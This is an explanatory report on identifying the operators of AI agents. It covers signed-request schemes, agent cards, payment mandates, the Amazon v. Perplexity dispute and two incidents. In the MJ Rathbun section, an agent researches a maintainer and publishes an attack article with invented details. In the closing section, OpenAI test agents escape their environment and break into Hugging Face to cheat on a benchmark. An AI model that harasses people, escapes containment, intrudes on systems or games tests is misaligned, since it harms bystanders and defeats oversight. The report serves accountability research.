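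**With a customer key that the platform hosts**, the abuser's requests might come from `c7312.browsers.example`. The hotel blocks that address without affecting anyone else, then reports customer 7312 to the platform, which can remove the key to protect other sites. Those sites keep accepting the key until their stored copies of the directory expire, so Singh recommends storing hosted directories for only minutes. His own software stores them for five.

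**With a key on the customer's own domain**, the requests come from a domain such as festival-rooms.example. The hotel can again block one customer without affecting the rest, but the blocked customer can return by paying to register another domain. To return under a hosted key, it would need a new account with the platform, which may be easy or hard to get depending on the platform's checks.

| | One platform key | Customer key hosted by the platform | Key on the customer's own domain |
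|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the hotel recognises | The platform | One customer's label, and the platform | A domain |
| Innocent customers a block affects at the hotel | 199 | None, if each customer has its own address | None |
| Where to complain | The platform | The platform, quoting the label | The domain's contact address, if it has one |
| Records that lead to the operator | The platform's logs of which customer used which browser, and when | The platform's record of who has the label | The domain's registration, the customer's own logs, and the platform's billing records |

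The designs require the platform to keep different records. With one platform key, the platform has to use its browser logs to work out which customer requested a particular page at a particular time. If it deletes those logs after 30 days and the hotel complains on day 40, the signature identifies only the platform. With a hosted customer key, the label is already in the hotel's own log. The platform needs only a list that matches labels to customers, which is far smaller and easier to keep for years.

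That list may contain little information about the customer. Singh describes three levels of checking. A host might confirm only that the customer holds the key, or also that it controls a domain, or also its legal identity. If a host checks only the key, even an honest host might be unable to name the customer when someone complains. Singh would require hosts to publish which checks they make. He also recommends a log of directory changes that the host can add to but not edit, so that people can later detect whether a key was added or removed without permission. Customers that have proved their identity to the host could appear publicly under a pseudonym.

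None of these duties binds anyone yet. Singh works for a company called Airlock Protocol and runs software for hosted directories, so he has a stake in the design. He acknowledges that the design leaves a conflict between holding operators accountable and protecting their privacy.

Of the three designs, a key on the customer's own domain is the best for an established company that wants sites to know it, but it may be the worst for tracing a dishonest operator. In Singh's comparison, the operator is the accountable party that a site can see. However, the site sees only a domain, whose owner may have bought it last week and kept their name out of the public registration records. The browser platform probably has a payment record, but the signature doesn't identify the platform. The hotel might be able to identify it from the IP address and ask. With the other two designs, the hotel would know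 whom to ask from the start.

Even if the platform gives each customer a separate key, the keys distinguish only its direct customers. In Ana's case, the direct customer is the software company, not the travel agency. If one agency misuses the assistant and the hotel blocks the software company's key, every other agency that rents the assistant also loses access, and the software company has to check its own logs to find out which agency was responsible.

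### Signature Agent Cards

A key directory contains keys and very little else. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a second file, the Signature Agent Card, in which the signer describes itself. The latest version is from 27 October 2026, and the working group has not adopted it. A card for Ana's assistant might look like this:

```
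{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/card",
  "client_name": "Example Travel Assistant",
  "client_uri": "https://assistant.example/about",
  "contacts": ["mailto:abuse@assistant.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.example/.well-known/
      http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "purpose": "travel booking",
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
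    "expected-user-agent": "Mozilla/5.0 TravelAssistant",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=2rps;max=10rps",
    "ips_uri": "https://assistant.example/ips.json"
  }
}
```

The `client_id` is the card's own address, and `jwks_uri` is the address of the key directory. A `trigger` of "fetcher" means a user's request started the agent, while "crawler" means it browses by itself. The signer uses `rfc9309-compliance` to claim that it obeys robots.txt, the file where a site lists which pages automated visitors should avoid. Other fields can give a logo, the name robots.txt rules use for the agent, the kind of content it looks for, the pages it usually requests and how a site can slow it down.

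Almost every field on the card is optional, including the contact address. The card has a field for a friendly name, but none for the operator's legal name or for the customer or user behind a particular request.

When a site's software fetches the card, it must check that the `client_id` exactly matches the address the card came from, and it must not follow a redirect. It should also ignore any key in the linked directory that lacks a signature showing that the key's holder agreed to be listed there. These checks connect the card to an address and a key, but don't test whether the card's description is true. Guerreiro and colleagues state that a valid card shows only that whoever controls the address published it, and they forbid sites from treating fields such as the purpose or the request rate as verified behaviour.

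Guerreiro and colleagues also define a format for registries, which are lists of links to cards or key directories. Anyone can publish a registry, and the proposal lets the publisher decide who belongs on it. The publisher may check an agent further before listing it. Cloudflare, which runs such a list, requires a contact method from the bots it verifies. If a registry accepts every submission, an entry on it adds no information beyond the card.

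The hotel can check some of the fields against its own logs. If it receives signed bookings from an IP address that isn't in the software company's `ips.json`, somebody may have stolen the key or copied a signature, or the company may have forgotten to update the file. The hotel can't tell which, but it can send a specific question to the contact address, with the times of the requests.

Even a dishonest card can help an investigator. If festival-rooms.example and four other domains give the same contact address, one person may well have set up all five, and the company that provides the mailbox may know who that is. A dated copy of the card also records what the signer claimed about itself, in case it later claims something else.

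But the owner of festival-rooms.example could put the name, logo and telephone number of Ana's travel agency on its card, and the keys would still verify and the `client_id` would still match. Before blaming the agency, an investigator would have to ask the agency about the card or check whether the agency's website links to it.

For hosted directories, Singh suggests giving each customer its own card, so that the hotel could look up `c7312.browsers.example` and find a name and a contact address. If the platform has checked its customers' legal identities, it can compare the name on the card with its records. The hotel can't make that comparison without the platform's help.

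## Shopping agents, the Amazon v. Perplexity case and the card networks' schemes

A signed request from a hosted agent identifies the provider but not the customer. When Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon, Amazon knew which customer's account was in use, but the traffic looked like an ordinary person using Google Chrome and did not identify Perplexity.

### Inside the customer's account

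Perplexity, an AI company, released the Comet browser in July 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. As Smith explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the appeals court's opinion, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The browser makes the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

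Suppose Ana asks Comet's assistant to reorder printer paper. She has already logged in to Amazon, so her browser holds a cookie, a string that Amazon set at login and that the browser sends back with each request. Amazon receives the same cookie from the same computer whether Ana or the assistant clicks "buy". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an agent that shares the user's cookies, passwords and stored data as "basically the user". The company hosting the model doesn't need to see them. Perplexity relied on this point in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), saying that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device.

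Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the User-Agent string, and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleges that Comet did neither. According to the complaint, as quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, Comet sends the same User-Agent string as Chrome, while other browsers with built-in agents use a distinct one.

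Imitating another browser so that pages display properly is common, and Educated Guesswork points out that even Chrome's user-agent string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". But that doesn't explain why Perplexity didn't label the agent's activity after Amazon asked it to.

Without a label to identify Comet, Amazon's engineers used forensic analysis of network traffic and browser data to separate its "browser fingerprint" from ordinary customer activity, according to the complaint. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a barrier against the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon calls this deliberate evasion. The two companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the User-Agent string in response to the block.

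| Question | What Amazon could tell from the traffic |
|---|---|
| Whose account is it? | The login shows this |
| Which software is in use? | Only what forensic work could reveal, and an update could undo that work |
| Did the customer or the agent make this click? | Amazon alleges that it could not tell |
| What did the customer ask for? | Nothing direct, because the instruction went to Perplexity |

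Among other remedies, Amazon asked the court to make Perplexity identify every Amazon account that Comet had accessed. Amazon presumably couldn't compile a complete list from its own logs.

A distinct User-Agent string would have been enough to identify an honest agent. A Web Bot Auth signature would be harder to add to Comet than to a hosted browser, because somebody would soon extract a private key shipped in every copy of the program. Perplexity would have to sign requests on its servers or give each copy its own key.

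### Whose permission counts

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity on Amazon's behalf to stop disguising Comet as Chrome, to identify its agents, and to respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. Identification matters largely because Amazon can only refuse an agent that it can recognise. In its public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

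Amazon said it wanted this control partly because hidden instructions on a web page could hijack Comet and expose a customer's data. It also said the agent might miss the best price and didn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Another reason was that advertisers pay Amazon to show their ads to people, so it has to filter out ad views by agents.

Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising business, and that the customer's permission was all Comet needed. It argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In court it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without Apple being thought to have accessed the store. It also argued that any intent behind the Assistant's actions belongs to the user. Amazon answered that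 Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, whereas Safari doesn't decide what to click next.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the main US law against hacking, and under a similar California law. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the agent out while the case continued. The courts have ruled on that request but have not held a trial.

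Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as PPC Land (2026) reported. She relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which held that users' consent was not enough to let the company keep using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy the customer data it had obtained there. She also refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's possible losses.

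The order never took effect. Judge Chesney had delayed it by a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March.

On 4 August a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel held that the Assistant can't be the "whoever" because it is a tool and not a person, and that, on the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon's computers. It found that Perplexity did not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Smith added that courts should resolve ambiguities in the CFAA against liability because it is mainly a criminal law, and that Amazon's reading might make its own customers accomplices.

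The panel therefore never decided whether Ana's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal, because that question arises only if Perplexity accessed the computers. In effect, the panel treated the customer as the agent's operator under the hacking laws, even though Perplexity's servers were choosing the steps. It left open whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept.

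None of this reasoning depended on the User-Agent string. If Comet had identified its agent on every request, the panel would probably have reached the same conclusion about who accessed Amazon's computers, although Amazon could have blocked the agent without going to court.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for agents entering secure systems (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

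Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on the record of how Comet works. At the time of the filing, no injunction was in force, and no court had decided whether Comet breaches Amazon's terms.

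Amazon had begun blocking another shopping agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. In a popup, Amazon told customers who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use what a customer puts in secure storage without seeing passwords or payment methods. About three weeks after the block, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests.

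### What Visa's protocol adds to a signed request

The card networks want agents to present credentials that shops can check. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. The protocol uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth and adds information about the customer and the payment. For example, Ana's assistant could use it to book the hotel in Lisbon with her Visa card.

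1. The software company behind the assistant applies to Visa's programme for agents. If Visa approves it, Visa lists the company's public key in a directory that Visa runs.
2. The assistant signs its requests to the hotel. Each signature includes a nonce and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
3. The assistant can add a signed object about Ana. This includes an identity token with disguised versions of her email address or telephone number, and context such as her country, postcode and device.
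4. At checkout it can add a second signed object about the payment. Depending on how the hotel takes payment, this may hold a hash of the card details or an encrypted payment credential.
5. The hotel checks the signatures against the key in Visa's directory. It also checks that the nonce is new and that the same nonce appears in each object. Without that last check, somebody could attach Ana's details to a different request.

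The hotel can use the disguised email address to look for a match among its existing guests. If it finds Ana, it can apply her loyalty discount without making her log in, so she has one less reason to give the assistant her password.

After these checks, the hotel knows that Visa has approved the agent's provider and that someone holding the provider's key sent the request. It also has the provider's statement that the customer is Ana. That statement is more trustworthy than an anonymous visitor's because Visa could remove a dishonest provider from the directory. But the provider signed it, not Ana, and it doesn't prove that she asked for this room. The travel agency that wrote the assistant's instructions doesn't sign anything either.

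Visa's wider programme for agents lets cardholders set limits and conditions on what an agent may spend, and Visa can apply them when the charge arrives. The hotel doesn't need to know Ana's limit, but she has to have set it through Visa's programme, because a limit she only mentioned in the chat won't stop a charge.

### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, has the user sign as well. It centers on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what somebody agreed to. The first version has three kinds of mandate.

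If Ana is present to approve the purchase, the hotel prepares a *cart mandate* with the room, dates, price and payment terms. The hotel signs it first, committing to that offer. Ana sees the final cart on her phone and approves it by signing with a key stored on the device, which she might unlock with a fingerprint. Her signature is tied to the cart's exact contents, so a later change to the price would be detectable.

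A user who wants the agent to buy while she is away signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. It describes what the agent may buy, under what conditions and until when. A separate *payment mandate* records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. It goes to the card network and the bank, which can use it to judge the risk of fraud.

Suppose rooms in Lisbon are scarce, and Ana leaves the assistant to book one overnight. At three in the morning it chooses a suite. In simplified form, the two sides have now signed this:

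```
Intent, signed by Ana:
    one room in Lisbon, 12-14 October
    refundable, total no more than EUR 150
    valid until 5 October

Cart, signed by the hotel:
    one suite in Lisbon, 12-14 October
    refundable, total EUR 400
```

Any software that has both records can detect that the price is €250 over the limit. The hotel, its payment processor or Ana's bank could refuse the purchase if the record reaches them and they check it. The check is easy because the limit is a number. If Ana had signed a request for "somewhere reasonable" instead, the check would depend on somebody's interpretation.

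If nobody checks and the charge goes through, Ana can dispute it with her bank. Her signature supports her claim about the €150 limit, and the hotel's signature shows what it sold. The bank can establish that the agent exceeded its authority without relying on the software company's logs or anyone's memory of the chat.

It would still need those logs to find out why. The model may have misread the price, the agency's instructions may have favoured suites, or hidden text on a listing may have steered the agent. Who bears the €250 depends on the card network's rules and the contracts between the parties, not on the mandates.

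The other arrangements leave less evidence of the same purchase. With only Visa's protocol, every check at the hotel succeeds because none of them involves the €150 limit. Visa can stop the charge if Ana set the limit in its programme. If she typed it only into the chat, the best evidence is the conversation log, which the software company holds and which may show that its own product was at fault. If she used an agent like Comet, which uses her login, the hotel's record shows only that Ana booked a suite.

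Signatures can also be used against the user. If the assistant showed Ana the €400 cart and she approved it half asleep, the earlier limit would help her very little. The assistant may also draft the intent mandate. If it wrote €450 and she signed without reading closely, the hotel could produce a valid signature for spending she never meant to authorize.

### How far these schemes have got

At launch, Google listed more than 60 organisations that supported AP2, including card networks and payment companies, but a company can support a protocol without yet accepting any purchases through it. In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents. Visa's network handles hundreds of millions of payments a day, so these were trials. Mastercard has a competing programme, Agent Pay, so a shop that wants to recognise every approved agent may have to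 work with more than one network.

Many shops seem willing to work with shopping agents. PPC Land quotes Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, who found almost all the merchants he spoke to "very keen to engage", and describes Amazon as the main exception among large British and American retailers. But Amazon is so large that not being able to shop there is a serious limitation for any agent that promises to shop anywhere.

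### The payer and the operator

Payment schemes have an advantage over Web Bot Auth in finding out who operates an agent, because a bank normally checks a customer's identity before it issues a card. The hotel can take Ana's booking without learning more about her than it needs. If something goes wrong, the payment can be traced to a bank that knows who she is, even if the agent instance stopped running seconds after the purchase. The parties can then reverse the payment, cancel the card or remove the provider from the scheme.

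However, the bank has checked the payer, who may be neither the user nor the operator. Before Comet, Perplexity offered "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected in November 2024. Kaba says this was partly because the arrangement could make it hard for customers to return goods. Amazon's records linked those orders to Perplexity's accounts, so Amazon would have needed Perplexity's help to identify the customers.

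Ana's booking has a similar gap. The card may belong to her firm while the travel agency controls the assistant. If the agency's instructions make its agents hoard rooms and then cancel them, the card identifies a client who knows nothing about it. The hotel can recover its money through the card, but it has to reach the agency to stop the hoarding. If the card is stolen, it identifies its owner, who had no part in the booking.

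The Comet dispute also shows that a site may need more than a known customer. Amazon already had an account and a means of payment for Comet's customers. It lacked Perplexity's agreement to keep its agent off the site, and a reliable sign that an agent was acting. If Perplexity had joined a scheme like Visa's, Amazon would have had the sign, but the two companies would still disagree about whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use the site.

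Outside shopping, there may be no payment to help trace an agent's operator. An agent that reads public pages, posts on a forum or sends messages doesn't present a card to the sites it uses. Visa's browsing tag covers approved agents that look around before buying, but while they browse, the site relies on Visa's check of the provider rather than a bank's check of a cardholder. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't make a payment there either, and its operator has good reason not to register it with anyone.

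## The MJ Rathbun account, a known agent with an unknown operator

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. The agent worked mostly on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, so anyone could read what it had done there. It didn't need a payment card to take part. Its operator later described how the agent worked but never gave a name.

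### The rejected code and the article

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) explains that the project was struggling with a surge of poor code from AI tools, so it required every contribution to involve a human who understood the changes.

On 10 February the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. The proposal, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cited tests in which the replacement was 24% faster in one case and 36% faster in another. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He had found this improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have.

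He knew he was dealing with an agent. The account identified itself as running on OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on its owner's machine with the AI models the owner picks. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, also noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, a running joke connected with OpenClaw's name.

The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word article on its own blog, dated 11 February. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. In the article, it accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised, but left the article up and kept submitting code to other projects. In a second post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that about a quarter of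 the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The maintainers eventually decided the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

### The search for the operator

Shambaugh asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He thought it was "impossible" to find out whose computer the agent was running on. Nobody has to register to run OpenClaw, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes it as storing all its data locally, with no central server between user and agent. In Ana's case, the hotel could complain to the software company that runs the assistant, but there was no such company for MJ Rathbun.

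"Impossible" may be too strong, because GitHub probably had an email address and some IP addresses for the account, and a court might have ordered it to disclose them. Shambaugh's posts don't describe any attempt to get such an order. He asked readers to help analyse the agent's public activity.

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the data. In a third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours into that stretch. He also plotted its activity by time of day, since the hours when a person sleeps can suggest where they live. But the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the plot mostly showed when Americans were using GitHub.

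Shambaugh also devised a test for anyone who claimed to own the agent. They had to send him a unique string in a private message and then post the same string from one of the agent's accounts, which a hoaxer couldn't access. Passing would prove control of an account at that moment, but it wouldn't reveal a name. The agent could also have passed by itself, since it had access to the same accounts.

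Six days after the article appeared, someone claiming to be the agent's operator posted a statement on its blog. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could fix bugs in scientific software. They said they had told it to schedule its own work and blog often, so that they could follow it without exchanging many messages, and that their messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the bad reaction, they said, they told it to "act more professional".

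The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data from the agent, and also made the agent's accounts less likely to lead anyone to the operator. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single provider's logs would cover everything the agent did.

### What the account could prove

The account gave investigators far more evidence than an anonymous web request would have, but most of it was about the software and very little was about the person operating it.

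| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The account's name and history | Many public actions came from one account, which other projects could recognise and block | Who opened the account and who else could use it |
| 59 hours of activity at regular intervals | Software did most of the work | Whether a person sent it instructions during that time |
| Writing style | An AI model wrote the article, and a person probably wrote the operator's statement | Who, if anyone, asked for the article |
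| The statement on the agent's blog | Its author could publish there | The author's name, and whether the statement is true |
| Two published copies of the agent's instructions, which match except for some missing lines | The agent may have used these instructions | Whether it was using them on 11 February |

The two copies are weaker evidence than they look, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog and may have controlled both. The differences in style are more convincing. Shambaugh pointed out in a fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, that the operator's statement contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight apostrophes and had many features typical of AI writing.

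Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. In favour of the first explanation, the agent researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have, and nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread. But the operator could have sent instructions at any time and may have invented the whole account of how the agent worked. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, which suggests a possible profit motive, although Shambaugh suspected unconnected opportunists.

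People do pose as agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and describes a great deal of human activity passed off as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of activity there came from people posing as bots. But the evidence that MJ Rathbun wasn't a complete hoax is much stronger than the evidence that nobody briefly instructed the agent to write about Shambaugh. A person would have struggled to keep up the account's activity for 59 hours, but could have typed "write something about him" in a few seconds without leaving any public trace.

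The agent's files might have settled this. However, the operator was deleting the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had also found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt.

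### One name, but how many agents?

It is unclear what "MJ Rathbun" refers to. According to its instruction file, SOUL.md, the agent would "wake up fresh" in each session, and its files were its memory. Chan and colleagues' definition ties an instance to one context window, so by that definition every session was a new instance. Counting instances this way would not help a maintainer who wants to block all of them.

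The operator also switched between several underlying models, so one may have written the code and another the article. Knowing the account name would not be enough to reproduce the behaviour. A researcher would also need to know which model was running on 11 February and what its instructions were.

Those instructions could change too. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to edit the file as it learns "who you are". MJ Rathbun's version called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that line or another about championing free speech had appeared, but said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thought the operator had probably written some of the file and the agent had added the rest.

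*Auditable Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in a security scan of OpenClaw. One add-on contained instructions for the agent to change its memory file, which influences its behavior in later sessions, and such a change can go unnoticed. OpenClaw's developers don't treat all such edits as security flaws, because the software is meant to let operators change their agents' files. But without a dated history of the changes, which Shambaugh had requested for SOUL.md, nobody can tell afterwards whose edits shaped the agent's behavior.

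Copying makes it even harder to count agents. Suppose the operator had copied all the agent's files to a second server and logged both copies in to the same GitHub account. The copies would start with the same memories and instructions, but one might then write code while the other wrote about Shambaugh, and neither would remember what the other had done. The public record would look the same as if one agent had done everything.

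One agent can also use many accounts. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* reports that, according to the security company Wiz, only about 17,000 people controlled the roughly 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 agents per person. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of agents.

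Asking the agent didn't identify its operator. In one comment, it wrote that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)" had deployed it, but that was the agent's own name. Shambaugh considered the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid much of this difficulty by having the law count "Algorithmic Corporations", or A-corps, instead. An A-corp would be a legal entity that could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, like an ordinary company. AIs would run it, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners.

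Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an action legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries that certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on narrower permissions to other AIs.

Suppose MJ Rathbun had belonged to an A-corp. The A-corp's manager could have let one agent submit code and another publish blog posts. If the article had carried the A-corp's certificate, Shambaugh could have traced it to the A-corp and its owner and sued the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues think the owner could also be responsible for harm that the owner could reasonably have prevented. It wouldn't matter how many copies had worked on the article or which models they used.

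That would provide the "thin" identity that connects an action to a person. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to also produce "thick" identity, through the incentives of the AIs that manage them. An A-corp owns the money and computing power that its AIs need to pursue their goals. A manager that shares control with an AI that has different goals may lose those resources, so managers have reason to be careful about whom they trust. A-corps that choose badly should eventually run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and the threat of damages should discourage it from causing harm.

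This depends on the AIs having something to lose. If an operator pays for an agent's server and models, as many do, the agent has no assets of its own for a court to take. It might still care about continuing its work, but the operator decides whether it can.

A larger problem is that nothing obliged the operator to register. Someone who stayed anonymous even after the story spread widely would be unlikely to register voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues themselves argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and discuss legal mandates.

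A mandate would need someone to enforce it. GitHub could require a certificate from every automated account. That would have affected MJ Rathbun because it openly identified itself as an agent, but the next operator could tell their agent to pose as a person. Companies that rent out servers or sell access to models could require the certificate instead. That would probably have caught MJ Rathbun's operator, who used both, but not someone running a freely downloadable model at home. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators traceable and oblige platforms to enforce them, and he acknowledges that safeguards at the big AI companies won't help with downloadable models.

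The certificate rule also seems better suited to contracts than to defamation. A supplier can refuse an order that lacks a certificate, but an article can damage someone's reputation whether or not it carries one. An agent could attach the certificate to its code but omit it from an article attacking someone. The victim would then need another way to connect the article to the A-corp or its owner.

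Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, that experts doubted existing law covers rogue agents, and that Congress was drafting bills. Lawsuits are of little use to someone in Shambaugh's position, who does not know which operator to sue.

A certificate on the article would not have shown whether the operator told the agent to write it. A court deciding what the owner could have prevented would still want the operator's messages and the history of SOUL.md. But if the owner had been registered, the court could at least have ordered the owner to preserve those records.

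## The Hugging Face intrusion and how the agent's developer was found

In July 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. For a week afterwards, OpenAI didn't know that the agents were its own, unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who knew whose agent it was and kept quiet.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the test environment by exploiting flaws in a service meant to give them only controlled access to software packages. Some then went to Hugging Face for material that would help them cheat on the test.

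### Two investigations of one break-in

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems, and it detects and stops them | Doesn't know that its agents are involved |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion and says the model is unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
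| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and reports them |
| 21 | | Confirms publicly that its models were responsible |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from the technical report OpenAI published after its investigation. The alert on 19 July was about agents in later test runs that had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so it found the evidence while investigating something else. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That describes the activity on OpenAI's side, but OpenAI relied on what Hugging Face told it to connect that activity to the break-in.

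OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. When Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents nine days later, OpenAI's first message still expressed only a customer's concern. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

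### What more than 17,000 events left out

Hugging Face had far more evidence than most victims get. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. Its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Staff compared these actions with the platform's own logs. Commercial AI models refused to analyse so many attack commands, so Hugging Face ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers and did in hours what it said would usually take days.

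The analysis showed which credentials the attacker had accessed and which activity was a decoy. Software was clearly doing the work, because the actions came from many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face suspected, almost correctly, that the agents ran on a framework built for security research.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was involved. It considered two possibilities: a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, and a downloadable model with no restrictions. Only a hosted model would leave account records with a provider for an investigator to check. In fact, the models' own developer was running them with reduced safeguards.

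The log didn't identify the model, partly because a command looks the same whichever model wrote it. Identifying the operator was even harder because the agents worked through other people's accounts and machines. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and sent much of their traffic through a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. They also kept files in a storage account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. An investigator who assumed the attacker owned any of these would have blamed someone who wasn't involved.

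The public account of who was involved still needed correcting after OpenAI came forward. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face amended its timeline to make clear that the agents had compromised a Modal customer's application, not Modal itself. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes another correction on 30 July, which clarified that the researchers who maintain ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's test.

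### How the two companies matched their evidence

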